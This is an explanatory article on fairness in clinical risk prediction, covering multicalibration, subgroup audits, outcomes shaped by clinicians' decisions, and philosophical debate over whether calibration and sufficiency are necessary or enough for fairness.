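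1. Divide the patients in each listed group into score bands, and compare predicted with observed risk in each band.
2. Find a group and band where the two differ by more than α.
3. Shift the predictions for those patients by the difference.
4. Repeat with the new scores until no listed group is off by more than α in any band.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the algorithm would raise the Black women's scores in the example from 20% to 40% and lower those of Black men and White women to 17.8%. White men's scores would stay at 20%, because their error of 0.2 points is within the tolerance. The algorithm would then check again, because the Black women now share a score of 40% with other patients, and correcting one group's scores can introduce errors in an overlapping group. If the list contained only groups defined by race alone or sex alone, the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

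The process must end because every correction makes the score more accurate. If a share m of all patients have predictions that are off by d on average, shifting those predictions by d reduces the average squared error by m × d². Correcting the Black women's scores, for instance, reduces it by 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections larger than α is limited. This is also why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that multicalibration, unlike equal error rates, fits with the aim of accurate prediction.

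That argument assumes that the true risk in each band is known. In practice the algorithm estimates it from a sample, and in a small band it may "correct" a difference that arose by chance. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a version that needs no list of groups, notes that earlier algorithms could overfit their training data in this way. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, shows that the number of patients needed grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many patients. Okoroafor also proves that for some collections of groups, measuring how far a finished score departs from multicalibration is computationally harder than building a multicalibrated score. This is a problem for a hospital or regulator that wants to check a score bought from a vendor.

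### Gains in the emergency models

Lett and colleagues set α at one percentage point and considered only groups that made up at least 0.1% of the sample. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across score bands. The table gives averages over the combinations of race, ethnicity and gender.

| Measure | No correction | Corrected for single attributes | Corrected for combinations |
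|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Admissions missed, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Correcting for combinations of attributes doubled the calibration gain in adults, but in children, correcting for single attributes had already achieved most of the gain. The share of children's admissions that the model missed fell from 10.8% with no correction to 10.2% with the correction for combinations.

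The gains from using combinations instead of single attributes varied by group. In adults, calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.062 for Asian men, from 0.104 to 0.088 for Hispanic women and from 0.102 to 0.089 for Black women. The share of admissions that the model missed changed less, falling from 20.5% to 19.2% for Asian men and from 16.1% to 15.3% for White women.

Even after the combined correction, these calibration errors were six to nine percentage points, far above the one-point tolerance used on the training data. The error for American Indian or Alaska Native men was higher, at 9.7 points, down from 11.9. But these men made only about 0.1% of visits, roughly 80 in each test half. If 80 visits were spread evenly over ten score bands, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an average error of about 11 points by chance. The confidence interval, from 3.3 to 15.9 points, is too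 wide to show whether predictions for this group are still wrong.

Expected calibration error also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. If one group's predictions are six percentage points too high and another's are six points too low, both groups have an error of 0.06, although the same score corresponds to risks 12 points apart. Reducing every group's error towards zero brings a score closer to sufficiency, but equal errors across groups don't prove that the score meets the criterion.

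The corrections reduced overall performance only slightly. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of that of the uncorrected models, and the main loss was some precision in the children's model at very high thresholds. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) argues that correcting a finished model can damage its ranking of patients, and proposes building multicalibration into training instead. The corrections did little such damage in the Boston data. Lett and colleagues leave open whether calibration or the miss rate matters more for bed planning.

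### Corrections in larger populations

Multicalibration works better with more patients. In *Addressing Bias in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues adapted Hébert-Johnson's algorithm for two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular risk (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX for fractures (1,116,324 patients). They defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups.

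The correction reduced the variance of mean calibration across groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for FRAX. Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical spread between groups fell by about 89% and 76%. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the researchers made the corrections on 70% of the patients, tested them on the other 30%, and used no group smaller than 5,000. That minimum would exclude American Indian and Alaska Native patients from the Boston adult data, since they made only 427 visits.

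Barda's test patients came from the same health organisation as the patients used for the correction. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) examined whether such gains last when the patients change. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that each group's predictions be right on average, though not necessarily at every score. In two experiments, one with patients from a different place and time and one simulating migration, the correction still reduced the groups' average error by 71.8%.

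### Searching for groups that nobody listed

An audit of predefined groups may miss the worst errors if they affect patients whom nobody thought to group together. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for such patients with a decision tree. The method finds the characteristic along which predicted and observed risk diverge most, splits the patients by that characteristic if the divergence is statistically significant, and repeats the search in each resulting group.

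They tried it on six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a large 1990s trial. All six looked similar overall, with C statistics of about 0.78 to 0.82 and generally good calibration. In the most detailed regression model, however, the tree identified 5,013 patients whose risk was underpredicted. A standard audit by race or sex would not have identified this group, whose members lived outside the United States, had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease.

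The method needs large errors or large samples. In simulations with 1,000 patients, it identified the characteristics behind a large error 92% of the time, but those behind a small one only 6% of the time. For a patient in the worst-affected group with a true risk of 20%, the predicted risk was about 29% with the large error and about 22% with the small one.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, ask the easier question of whether any badly calibrated group exists. They train models on part of the data to predict where the risk score errs. They then rank the remaining patients by predicted error and add up the actual errors in that order. If the running total climbs higher than chance would allow, some group's predictions are wrong. In an audit of a mortality model, this test had more than twice the power of existing ones. Feng and colleagues note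 that methods which locate or repair the faulty groups typically need at least tens of thousands of records to offer any statistical guarantee. A negative result from their own test is weak reassurance in a small hospital, because the test can miss a real error there.

Modenesi and colleagues, who audited the care-management data by separating patients into sets with similar medical histories, also applied this method to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts death among intensive care patients, and reported which groups they could not test. Across 20,923 stays in 40 hospitals, the score predicted 11.0% mortality, compared with 8.1% observed. Much of the error came from a low-risk set containing half of the stays, where the score predicted 5.4% mortality and 2.4% was observed. In a moderate-risk set, the score was nearly right, predicting 5.7% when 5.4% was observed, so lowering every prediction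 to fix the overall error would have made the predictions for that set too low.

The racial comparisons were much less informative. The researchers could compare Black and White patients in only two sets and found no significant gap. They could not compare Hispanic and White patients, because most of the Hispanic patients were in about four hospitals and any difference might have come from those hospitals.

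Hidden groups need not be demographic. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used a clustering algorithm to group chest X-rays from a dataset of 223,228 and tested a model that detects an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to about 0.9 across these groups, a wider range than across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and race. The groups mostly reflected how the image was taken, including the angle and any tubes or pacemakers in view. An enlarged heart was also much more common in some groups than in others, which affects accuracy. The study did not measure calibration.

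### When the outcome is a doctor's decision

All these methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration addresses bias introduced when an algorithm learns from data, not bias already in the data. Clinicians decide on emergency admissions, so any difference in how readily they admit patients from different groups becomes part of the recorded outcome.

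Suppose 30% of patients with certain symptoms need admission in both group A and group B. Doctors admit all the patients who need it in group A but only two thirds of those in group B, so the recorded admission rates are 30% and 20%. If the groups were equal in size, a model that ignores group membership would give every patient a score of 25%. Multicalibration would then raise group A's score to 30% and lower group B's to 20%. The scores would match the recorded admission rates exactly, but the model's error in predicting group B's need would double from five points to ten.

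Switching to separation would not solve the problem, because miss rates are calculated from the same records. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients in group B need admission and doctors admit only 200 of them. If the model flags 180 of those 200, its recorded miss rate is 10%. If it also flags none of the 100 whom doctors wrongly sent home, the records count those 100 as correct predictions, but the model has missed 120 of the 300 patients who needed admission, or 40%.

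The Boston data cannot show whether this happened there. Black and Hispanic adults had much lower admission rates than White adults, but they may have been less ill on average. Lett and colleagues note that emergency departments often serve people with little access to other care, and such patients may come in with milder problems. They also cite earlier studies in which Black and Hispanic patients waited longer to see a doctor, so unequal treatment is a plausible explanation too.

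Outcomes that do not depend on the original decision would provide better evidence. Researchers could follow the patients whom doctors sent home and count how many died or returned seriously ill within a few days. In the invented example, 80 of every 100 patients in group B go home, and ten of those 80 needed admission. In group A, none of those sent home did. If real patients with the same score and similar symptoms showed such a difference, it would suggest that doctors had required stronger signs of illness before admitting patients from group B. Counting return visits would miss patients who go to another hospital or avoid returning. Doctors who do not know the patients' race could also review a sample of records and judge who needed admission.

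Missed diagnoses cause the same problem. Researchers can estimate how many cases doctors miss in each group by giving a random sample from every group the same test and checking what share of the cases found in each were already in the records.

Validation against more complete records can also expose missed cases. QFracture, a British score for fracture risk, was built from records that probably left out some fractures. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* found that QFracture underpredicted fractures in British patients, as an earlier study had found in Israel. Researchers would need to compare how complete each group's records are to learn whether missed fractures also made the score unfair.

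*Against reflexive recalibration* therefore objects to adjusting a score for a group without asking why the predictions were wrong. It criticises researchers who found that the Framingham heart-risk score overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and then recalibrated it without discussing the cause. Lower scores were right if these groups really had less heart disease, but if doctors had missed more of their heart disease, recalibration would have hidden the missed cases.

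### Delayed discharge in Ontario

*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* raises the problems of correcting several groups at once and of an outcome that staff decide. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues used 8.9 million hospital admissions of people aged 65 and over in Ontario, Canada, to predict who would have a delayed discharge within 90 days. A discharge was delayed if the patient no longer needed acute care but could not yet safely leave, which happened in 8.9% of cases.

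They trained their models on a sample balanced between delayed and other cases, so the raw predictions were far too high. A single logistic recalibration for all patients reduced the better model's calibration error from 0.323 to 0.138 and left its AUC at 0.82. However, it widened the relative differences in calibration error between groups. The largest differences were between women and men, and between people in neighbourhoods with high residential instability (where more residents live alone or rent) and everyone else.

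This result sounds worse than it is, because the researchers compared groups by dividing one group's error by the other's. Suppose patients in two groups have a score of 40%, but their actual risks are 12% and 7%. The errors are 28 and 33 points, a ratio of about 1.2. If recalibration lowers the score to 10% for both groups, the errors fall to 2 and 3 points, but the ratio rises to 1.5. Predictions are now much better for both groups. Sufficiency hasn't changed, since patients with the same score still have risks of 12% and 7%. The ratio rises because recalibration removes the error the groups shared, so the difference between them makes up more of the remaining error.

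The calibration errors are also puzzling. An average error of 0.138 is larger than the overall rate of delayed discharge. A simpler model in the same study had a nearly perfect calibration intercept and slope after recalibration, yet its error was 0.144, perhaps because the measure gave a few patients with very high scores as much weight as the many with low ones. If so, the ratios between groups may also depend heavily on those few patients.

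Ghazalbash and colleagues then recalibrated the model separately for different groups. Separate adjustments for people in stable and unstable neighbourhoods worked best, bringing the ratio between women and men to 0.975. But the ratios for rural residents and for unstable neighbourhoods remained between 1.21 and 1.36, outside the study's acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2. Separate adjustments for women and men nearly equalised their errors but did less well for residential instability. The researchers did not try multicalibration, which is meant for this situation because it rechecks every listed group after each correction.

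A single adjustment can be enough when most of the error is the same across groups. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, one logistic recalibration improved the model's calibration overall and across patient subgroups in a New York health system.

In Ontario, even perfect calibration in every group would not settle what a delayed discharge measures. A member of the care team, such as a doctor or discharge planner, decides when to record one. If staff do this later for some patients than for others with the same needs, the model's predictions will reflect the difference. Delays also depend on whether a patient has somewhere to go, and predicted risk was higher in northern Ontario than in the east. A hospital that wants to free beds needs to predict delays whatever their cause. If it uses the same score to decide who gets extra support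 at home, it could pass over people who need help just as much but live where care homes have more room.

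## Arguments over whether sufficiency is necessary or enough for fairness

Sufficiency is not necessary for fairness if a fair score can fail it, and it is not enough if an unfair score can satisfy it. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether it is necessary, using invented cases simple enough for readers to agree on what is fair.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a population in which each person randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A lottery then sends each person to room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use room assignments, only the one relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Hedden concludes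 that this predictor is perfectly fair.

The table assumes that coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of those people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
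| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, including equal error rates and predictive parity. The usual conflict between criteria does not explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. The predictor satisfies only calibration by group, which is guaranteed here because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room. If the predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

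Passing this test does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, object that Hedden supports calibration only by ruling out the other criteria. Hedden does also argue briefly that if the same score corresponds to different chances in two groups, using it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden adds that this reason may support only sufficiency, since calibration's further requirement that a score of 10% mean a 10% risk is about accuracy.

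Hedden also considers coins without labels. If everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance, a predictor can be calibrated by group only if it uses the room. Calibration then conflicts with the rule against using group membership, and Hedden leans towards keeping calibration and giving up the rule. Developers deciding whether to remove race from a clinical score can face the same choice.

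### Whether the coins resemble patients

A coin's chance of landing heads is a property of that coin, and someone could measure it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can repeat a 50-year-old's next ten years to measure that person's chance of dying of cancer, so researchers follow a thousand people aged 50 for ten years and apply the proportion who die of cancer to the next 50-year-old.

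In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that this difference matters morally. They say that judging people by what similar people did conflicts with a duty to treat them as individuals, so it needs a justification. Part of that justification might be that groups share the harm of wrong predictions proportionately. Equal error rates could then be necessary for predictions about people, even though they are not necessary for predictions about coins. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, only that Hedden's example does not rule it out.

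Their objection is weaker in medicine than in criminal justice. They accept that an emergency doctor should use statistics about other people when this improves a patient's chance of survival, and most patients want their doctor to learn from earlier cases. Hedden also gives a version of the argument without coins, which takes any calibrated score and assigns people to rooms at random. For example, a hospital might assign patients with chest pain to two wards by lottery, and one ward might by chance get more patients whose risk is close to the treatment threshold. The score would produce more errors in that ward without being unfair to its patients.

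Hedden acknowledges that racial groups differ from wards because race affects people's lives and has been a basis for oppression. A more important difference for clinical scores is that they contain only what somebody measured, while a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the toss. If a score makes more errors among Black patients, their true risks may be closer to the threshold, or doctors may have ordered fewer tests for them. Unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, as the coin example shows, but Hedden accepts that they can be evidence of it.

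### Which group a patient belongs to

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes scores "mean the same thing" in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Black and White people of two ages and two sexes form eight groups of equal size, and everyone has a score of 8. The outcome occurs in 80% of each racial group and each age group, but in 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women.

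Emily is a 20-year-old White woman. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if she is classed by race or by age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three. Calibration by race does not determine which figure is hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that checking more groups will not solve it, because only a perfect score could be calibrated in every possible group.

This is a good reason not to present calibration by race as a guarantee to each patient, but a failure of calibration can still do harm. A doctor who knows that a score of 8 means a 92.5% probability for men and 67.5% for women would ignore useful information by treating both as 80%. The doctor can see that 70% is a better guide than 80% for Emily without knowing her one true probability.

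Hu also discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eva's argument that calibration is not necessary for fairness. In Eva's example, a score of 1 in 20 corresponds to an actual risk of 3 in 80 for young drivers and 1 in 40 for old drivers, so it makes safer old drivers look as risky as young ones. At a score of 1 in 10, the error favours old drivers. Eva concludes that the score is fair to both age groups overall because the two errors offset each other. Hu doubts that this would console an old driver whom the score treats worse. It would console patients even less, because if a score leads doctors to withhold a drug from an older patient who needs it, giving the drug to another older patient who doesn't need it does not repair the harm.

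### Choosing for oneself and being judged by others

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the score. In their first example, Ann and Bob choose films using scores they treat as their chances of enjoying each film. A film they enjoy is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the chance is above 50%. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, correct scores give an average value of 0.25 per film offered.

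The scores are correct for women but not for men, so Bob watches films he will probably dislike and skips others he would probably enjoy. Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination against men and show that equal error rates would not prevent it. If men's mistakes involve films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, and women's involve films they have a 40% chance of enjoying, men lose an average of 0.8 per mistake and women only 0.2.

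Loi and Heitz's second example is a judge who uses "high risk" and "low risk" labels to decide which prisoners to release. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not have reoffended are equally likely to be kept in prison, neither sex is worse off, even if men and women labelled "high risk" have different chances of reoffending. Loi and Heitz conclude that the labels violate sufficiency without being unfair.

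This example does little to show that a risk score can fail sufficiency and still be fair. The scores are calibrated in both sexes, and only the labels based on them fail sufficiency, which often happens even when everyone has the same threshold. Loi and Heitz also give each sex its own threshold to equalise the error rates. A man and a woman with the same risk can then get different decisions, which many people would call unfair even if the average harm is equal. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen makes a broader case against sufficiency being necessary for fairness, claiming that in ordinary hiring people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

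### Insurance premiums

Baumann and Loi argue for sufficiency in private insurance. Under actuarial fairness, a long-standing ideal, each customer's premium should equal that customer's expected claims. Insurers see only actual claims, which depend partly on luck, so instead of checking this for individuals, they can check whether customers who pay the same premium have the same average claims in every group. If men and women both pay $1,000 a year, but men claim $1,000 on average and women claim $800, the insurer is overcharging women by $200.

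Separation is a poor test of fairness in insurance. It compares the premiums of men and women who made the same claims, but two equally careful drivers can have very different claims if one is unlucky.

The argument assumes that insurance is a trade in which people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Baumann and Loi set aside two other aims, subsidising people with low incomes and subsidising people at high risk. Many public health systems pursue both. When a scheme is meant to make healthy people help pay for sick people, it charges equal premiums for unequal risks on purpose, so failing sufficiency is not a fault. European law also limits how closely premiums can follow risk. In 2012 the European Court of Justice stopped private insurers from using sex to set prices, even where men and women have different expected claims.

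An insurer that charges sick people more is matching price to risk, whereas a doctor who uses the same risk estimate is usually trying to reduce the risk. An argument about premiums therefore does not settle who should get treatment.

### The moral case for separation

People often say that fairness requires treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that this principle can support either sufficiency or separation. Sufficiency counts patients as alike if they have the same score, and separation if they have the same outcome.

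Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prefer separation when a score helps to allocate limited health care. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should have equal chances whatever their background, and that inequalities are justified only if they benefit the worst-off. Wang and colleagues infer that patients with similar medical needs should have similar chances of being correctly given priority. They propose a measure for outcomes that happen over time, which extends the C statistic to pairs of patients from different groups:

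xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, patient i in group a, patient j in group b).

Here T is the time until the event, such as a heart attack. The measure gives the chance that, when a patient from group a has the event before a patient from group b, the patient from group a also has the higher score. This comparison can show that a score ranks one group's patients too low against everyone else, which separate C statistics for each group cannot show.

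But a gap in such a measure does not prove that the score is wrong. In the invented statin example, every predicted risk was correct, but 80% of group A had a 4% risk and 80% of group B had a 12% risk. The equivalent measure for a yes-or-no outcome, counting ties as half, is 0.32 when the person who has the event is in group A and the person who does not is in group B, and 0.87 when the groups are swapped. Most of group A's events happen to people whose risk was low, so even correct scores rank them below many people in group B who stay well.

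Wang and colleagues also argue that a perfectly calibrated score can put patients in entirely the wrong order. This can happen with a score that satisfies only mean calibration or only sufficiency. Under sufficiency, for example, a score of 5% could correspond to a 10% risk in every group while a score of 10% corresponded to a 5% risk. Calibration by group rules this out because it requires patients with a score of 10% to have twice the actual risk of patients with a score of 5%.

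The case for separation is strongest when the outcome already exists. A woman with an ovarian tumour needs treatment whether or not a score detects it, so women with tumours can reasonably demand the same chance of detection whatever their group. Even then, lowering the threshold for one group would mean more unneeded operations for its members, and a better test would serve them better. The case is weaker for a future outcome, such as a heart attack in eight years' time. Someone with a 4% risk who later has a heart attack had no stronger claim to a statin at the time of the decision than anyone else with a 4% risk.

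Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long thinks fairness requires weighing the risk and harm of errors equally in each group. This can justify different thresholds if an error harms one group more. For instance, an unneeded follow-up scan does more harm to a patient who loses a day's pay.

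In rare cases, calibrated scores can produce decisions with equal error rates, which satisfies both sides. This is possible because separation of the score is stricter than equal error rates in the decision. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 80% and 20%. In each group, the decision rule flags everyone with the condition and 20% of the people without it. Flagged people have a score of 95% in the first group and 56% in the second, and each score matches the share of them who have the condition. Real scores are unlikely to meet both requirements this way.

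### Withheld information

That sufficiency is not enough for fairness can be argued from a single example. In each of two groups, A and B, half the people have a 5% risk and half have a 25% risk. The score gives everyone in group A their true risk, but it gives everyone in group B the average, 15%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 500 people with a 5% risk | 5% | 15% |
| Score of 500 people with a 25% risk | 25% | 15% |
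| People treated at a 20% threshold | 500 | 0 |
| Expected events among people left untreated | 25 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| C statistic | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The score is calibrated in group B, because 150 of the 1,000 people there are expected to have the event. Yet with a treatment threshold of 20%, doctors treat everyone in group A with a 25% risk but nobody in group B.

Lowering the threshold to 10% changes the harm but doesn't remove it, because doctors then treat all of group B, including 500 people whose risk is only 5%. An auditor who compared only missed cases would find none in group B and 17% in group A, and might conclude that the score served group B better. The C statistics show the problem at any threshold.

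*Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that Eva also denies that sufficiency is enough, and proposes a further requirement, base rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores must match the differences between their base rates. If base rates are 10% and 20% but every score is half the actual risk, the average scores are 5% and 10%, so the score is sufficient but fails Eva's test. However, *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. Any score calibrated in each group passes it, including the one in the table, where both groups have an average score and a base rate of 15%.

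Why the information is missing affects the moral judgement. For example, a developer might deliberately discard blood test results for group B. Hedden allows for this kind of objection, accepting that calibration is probably not enough because fairness may also restrict how an algorithm works internally.

The same harm can occur when the algorithm applies one rule to everyone. Suppose that the score is based on a blood test for people who have had one, and is 15% for everyone else. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B have had the test, regardless of their risk, doctors using a 20% threshold treat 450 of the 500 high-risk people in group A but 50 of the 500 in group B. The score does not use group membership, and people with the same score have the same risk in both groups.

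According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. If group B is disadvantaged, a health system that could easily test more of its members but does not would fail this standard. Deciding what is reasonable still takes judgement, because an improvement might require anything from a cheap blood test to an expensive new ten-year study of heart disease.

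### Shared decisions and competition for treatment

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes between polar and non-polar decisions. In a polar decision, people generally want the prediction to go one way, as when a score allocates a scarce treatment that would benefit everyone being considered. In a non-polar decision, doctors use the score to balance benefits against harms for one patient, so patient and doctor both want an accurate prediction. A woman deciding whether to have advanced ovarian surgery gains nothing from a risk estimate that is too high or too low. The Greenwall Foundation's *A Rubric for Algorithmic Fairness for Predictive Analytics in Healthcare* describes such choices as shared decisions that should fit the patient's values and preferences.

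Paulus and Kent hold that fairness concerns apply only to polar decisions. In non-polar ones, they worry instead about bias in the model or its data. This usage may be too narrow, since a patient who gets worse advice because of race can obviously complain of unfairness. But the distinction explains why calibration matters so much in shared decisions. Every patient needs a correct risk estimate, and unequal error rates give nobody a reason to want an incorrect one. Calibration is still not enough, because people in group B above would want to know whether their own risk was 5% or 25%.

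When patients compete for places, someone with a 10% risk may prefer a score of 20%. Accuracy alone cannot settle this conflict between patients, but sufficiency still matters if a hospital wants to help the people at highest risk. A hospital might instead aim to prevent as many events as possible, give future cases in every group the same chance of help, or favour the worst-off group. Paulus and Kent's distinction shows when a hospital has to choose between such aims, but not which to choose.

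A score can also serve both kinds of decision. A low estimate of kidney function helps a patient seeking a place on the transplant list, but it can keep the same patient from getting a full dose of a cancer drug. Lung cancer screening has harms as well as benefits, so it can be a shared decision when there are enough scanners, but patients may have to compete for it when there are too few. Developers who test a score before release may therefore not know which concerns will apply.

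Loi and Heitz's two examples separate cases where people use a score for their own choices from cases where someone else uses it to decide about them. A surgeon treating an unconscious patient decides for someone else, yet both have reason to want the risk estimated correctly. In medicine, whether the interests of patient and decision-maker agree is therefore a better guide than who makes the decision.

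### Equal risk and unequal benefit

Even a score that captures all the available information about risk may not show who should be treated. The benefit of treatment for people with score r in group a is

P(event without treatment | R = r, A = a) − P(event with treatment | R = r, A = a).

Sufficiency can make the first probability equal across groups, provided that the outcome is what happens without treatment. It does not constrain the second.

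Two groups might each have a 20% risk of an event, which treatment lowers to 15% in group A but only to 18% in group B. In both groups, 3% of treated people suffer a side effect as serious as the event. Treating 1,000 people in group A prevents 50 events and causes 30 side effects. In group B it prevents 20 events and causes 30 side effects, so it does more harm than good. A score of 20% is correct in both groups, but doctors who apply the same treatment threshold to both will make the wrong decision in one of them.

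Pfohl and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their statin study by assuming that the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, so patients with equal risks get equal reductions in risk. If that assumption fails, ranking people by risk can also give scarce places to patients who benefit less. For example, a treatment that lowers one patient's risk from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10% reduces risk five times as much for the second patient.

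Differences in benefit are much harder to test than differences in risk. Nobody can observe the same patient with and without treatment, so researchers need trials that compare treated and untreated people, with enough patients in each subgroup to detect a difference. The subgroup net benefit proposed by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues already includes the proportion of cases that treatment prevents, so where such evidence exists, evaluators could use a separate proportion for each subgroup.

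Even when the benefit of a treatment is known, deciding who gets it is a moral choice, especially when the benefit depends on circumstances that a health system could change. Suppose the treatment works less well in group B only because its patients cannot afford the follow-up prescriptions. Side effects aside, 100 places would prevent about five events in group A or about two in group B. Giving them all to group A would prevent more illness but leave the poorer group with no places. Paying for group B's prescriptions could make the places equally valuable to both groups without changing anyone's risk score.

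## What medicine and machine learning take from each other

Clinical researchers and computer scientists arrived at nearly the same test, but two reviews from 2025 show that little of each field's work has reached the other.

In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of literature for measures of whether a clinical model disadvantages particular groups or individuals. They screened 820 records, included 41 studies and found 62 fairness metrics, only 18 of them designed for healthcare. Twenty of the studies came from AI venues, 13 from biomedical research and 8 from applied ethics.

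| What the metric compares | Metrics | Designed for healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or decisions, ignoring outcomes | 15 | 3 |
| Discrimination (ranking of patients) | 11 | 4 |
| Calibration | 5 | 1 |
| Overall prediction error | 5 | 0 |
| Error rates or predictive values at a threshold | 18 | 6 |
| Accuracy and similar summaries at a threshold | 7 | 3 |
| Clinical utility at a threshold | 1 | 1 |

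Of the 62 metrics, 33 depend on a decision threshold, including seven from the first row, while only five measure calibration. Five is a slight undercount of the metrics related to sufficiency, because the 18 metrics in the fifth row include predictive parity. These counts show how many metrics researchers have proposed, which may not match how often they use each one.

Matos and colleagues consider equal calibration across groups desirable in principle but advise caution with all five calibration metrics. Two are definitions without a clear procedure for computing them. The other three reduce calibration to a single number, and two of those treat overestimation and underestimation alike. Clinical researchers can already check calibration by plotting a curve for each group, and Matos and colleagues want those curves reported with any calibration metric. They advise against equalised odds,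 despite its popularity, because it combines two error rates and so is hard to interpret. They also advise against concordance imparity, which Gauen and colleagues used to test PREVENT, because researchers have not validated it enough.

The other review, Rountree and Lin's *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined practice in 23 highly cited papers on cardiovascular risk models and 22 on covid-19 models. None of the 45 evaluated a fairness metric. The reviewers had expected the covid-19 papers to do better, because fairness metrics were well established by the time researchers wrote those papers.

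The result partly reflects what the reviewers counted as a fairness metric. Their list of common metrics has six entries, all for yes-or-no decisions and none based on calibration. Some of the 45 papers compared discrimination or calibration between subgroups, but Rountree and Lin class this as ordinary performance assessment. A paper with a calibration curve for each ethnic group would test sufficiency directly, yet the reviewers would still count it as not addressing fairness. The sample was also narrow. The reviewers searched PubMed in January 2025 for "fairness" together with "risk prediction" and found five papers on new clinical models that made fairness metrics central.

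Rountree and Lin partly blame a lack of diverse data. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers that recorded race or ethnicity, more than half the participants came from one group. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because one study had over 9 million patient records. Fewer than 15% came from people recorded as belonging to minority groups, but even 10% would be 900,000 people. The reviewers accept that some studies had enough data and did not use it for this purpose.

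### What medicine gains

A shared name would make existing work easier to find. Harris and colleagues wrote about "transportability", Neher and Wolfson about "differential performance" and Barda and colleagues about "subpopulation calibration", although all three were concerned with whether predictions remain reliable in different groups. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant studies because they did not search for the words "bias", "parity" or "disparity".

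The formal definition of sufficiency is also more precise than much clinical writing. When researchers report that a score "performed similarly" in men and women, they may mean that it ranked patients equally well within each sex, that its average error was similar, or that a given score corresponded to the same risk in both. Sufficiency means only the last, so a journal editor who wants evidence of it can ask for calibration curves instead of C statistics.

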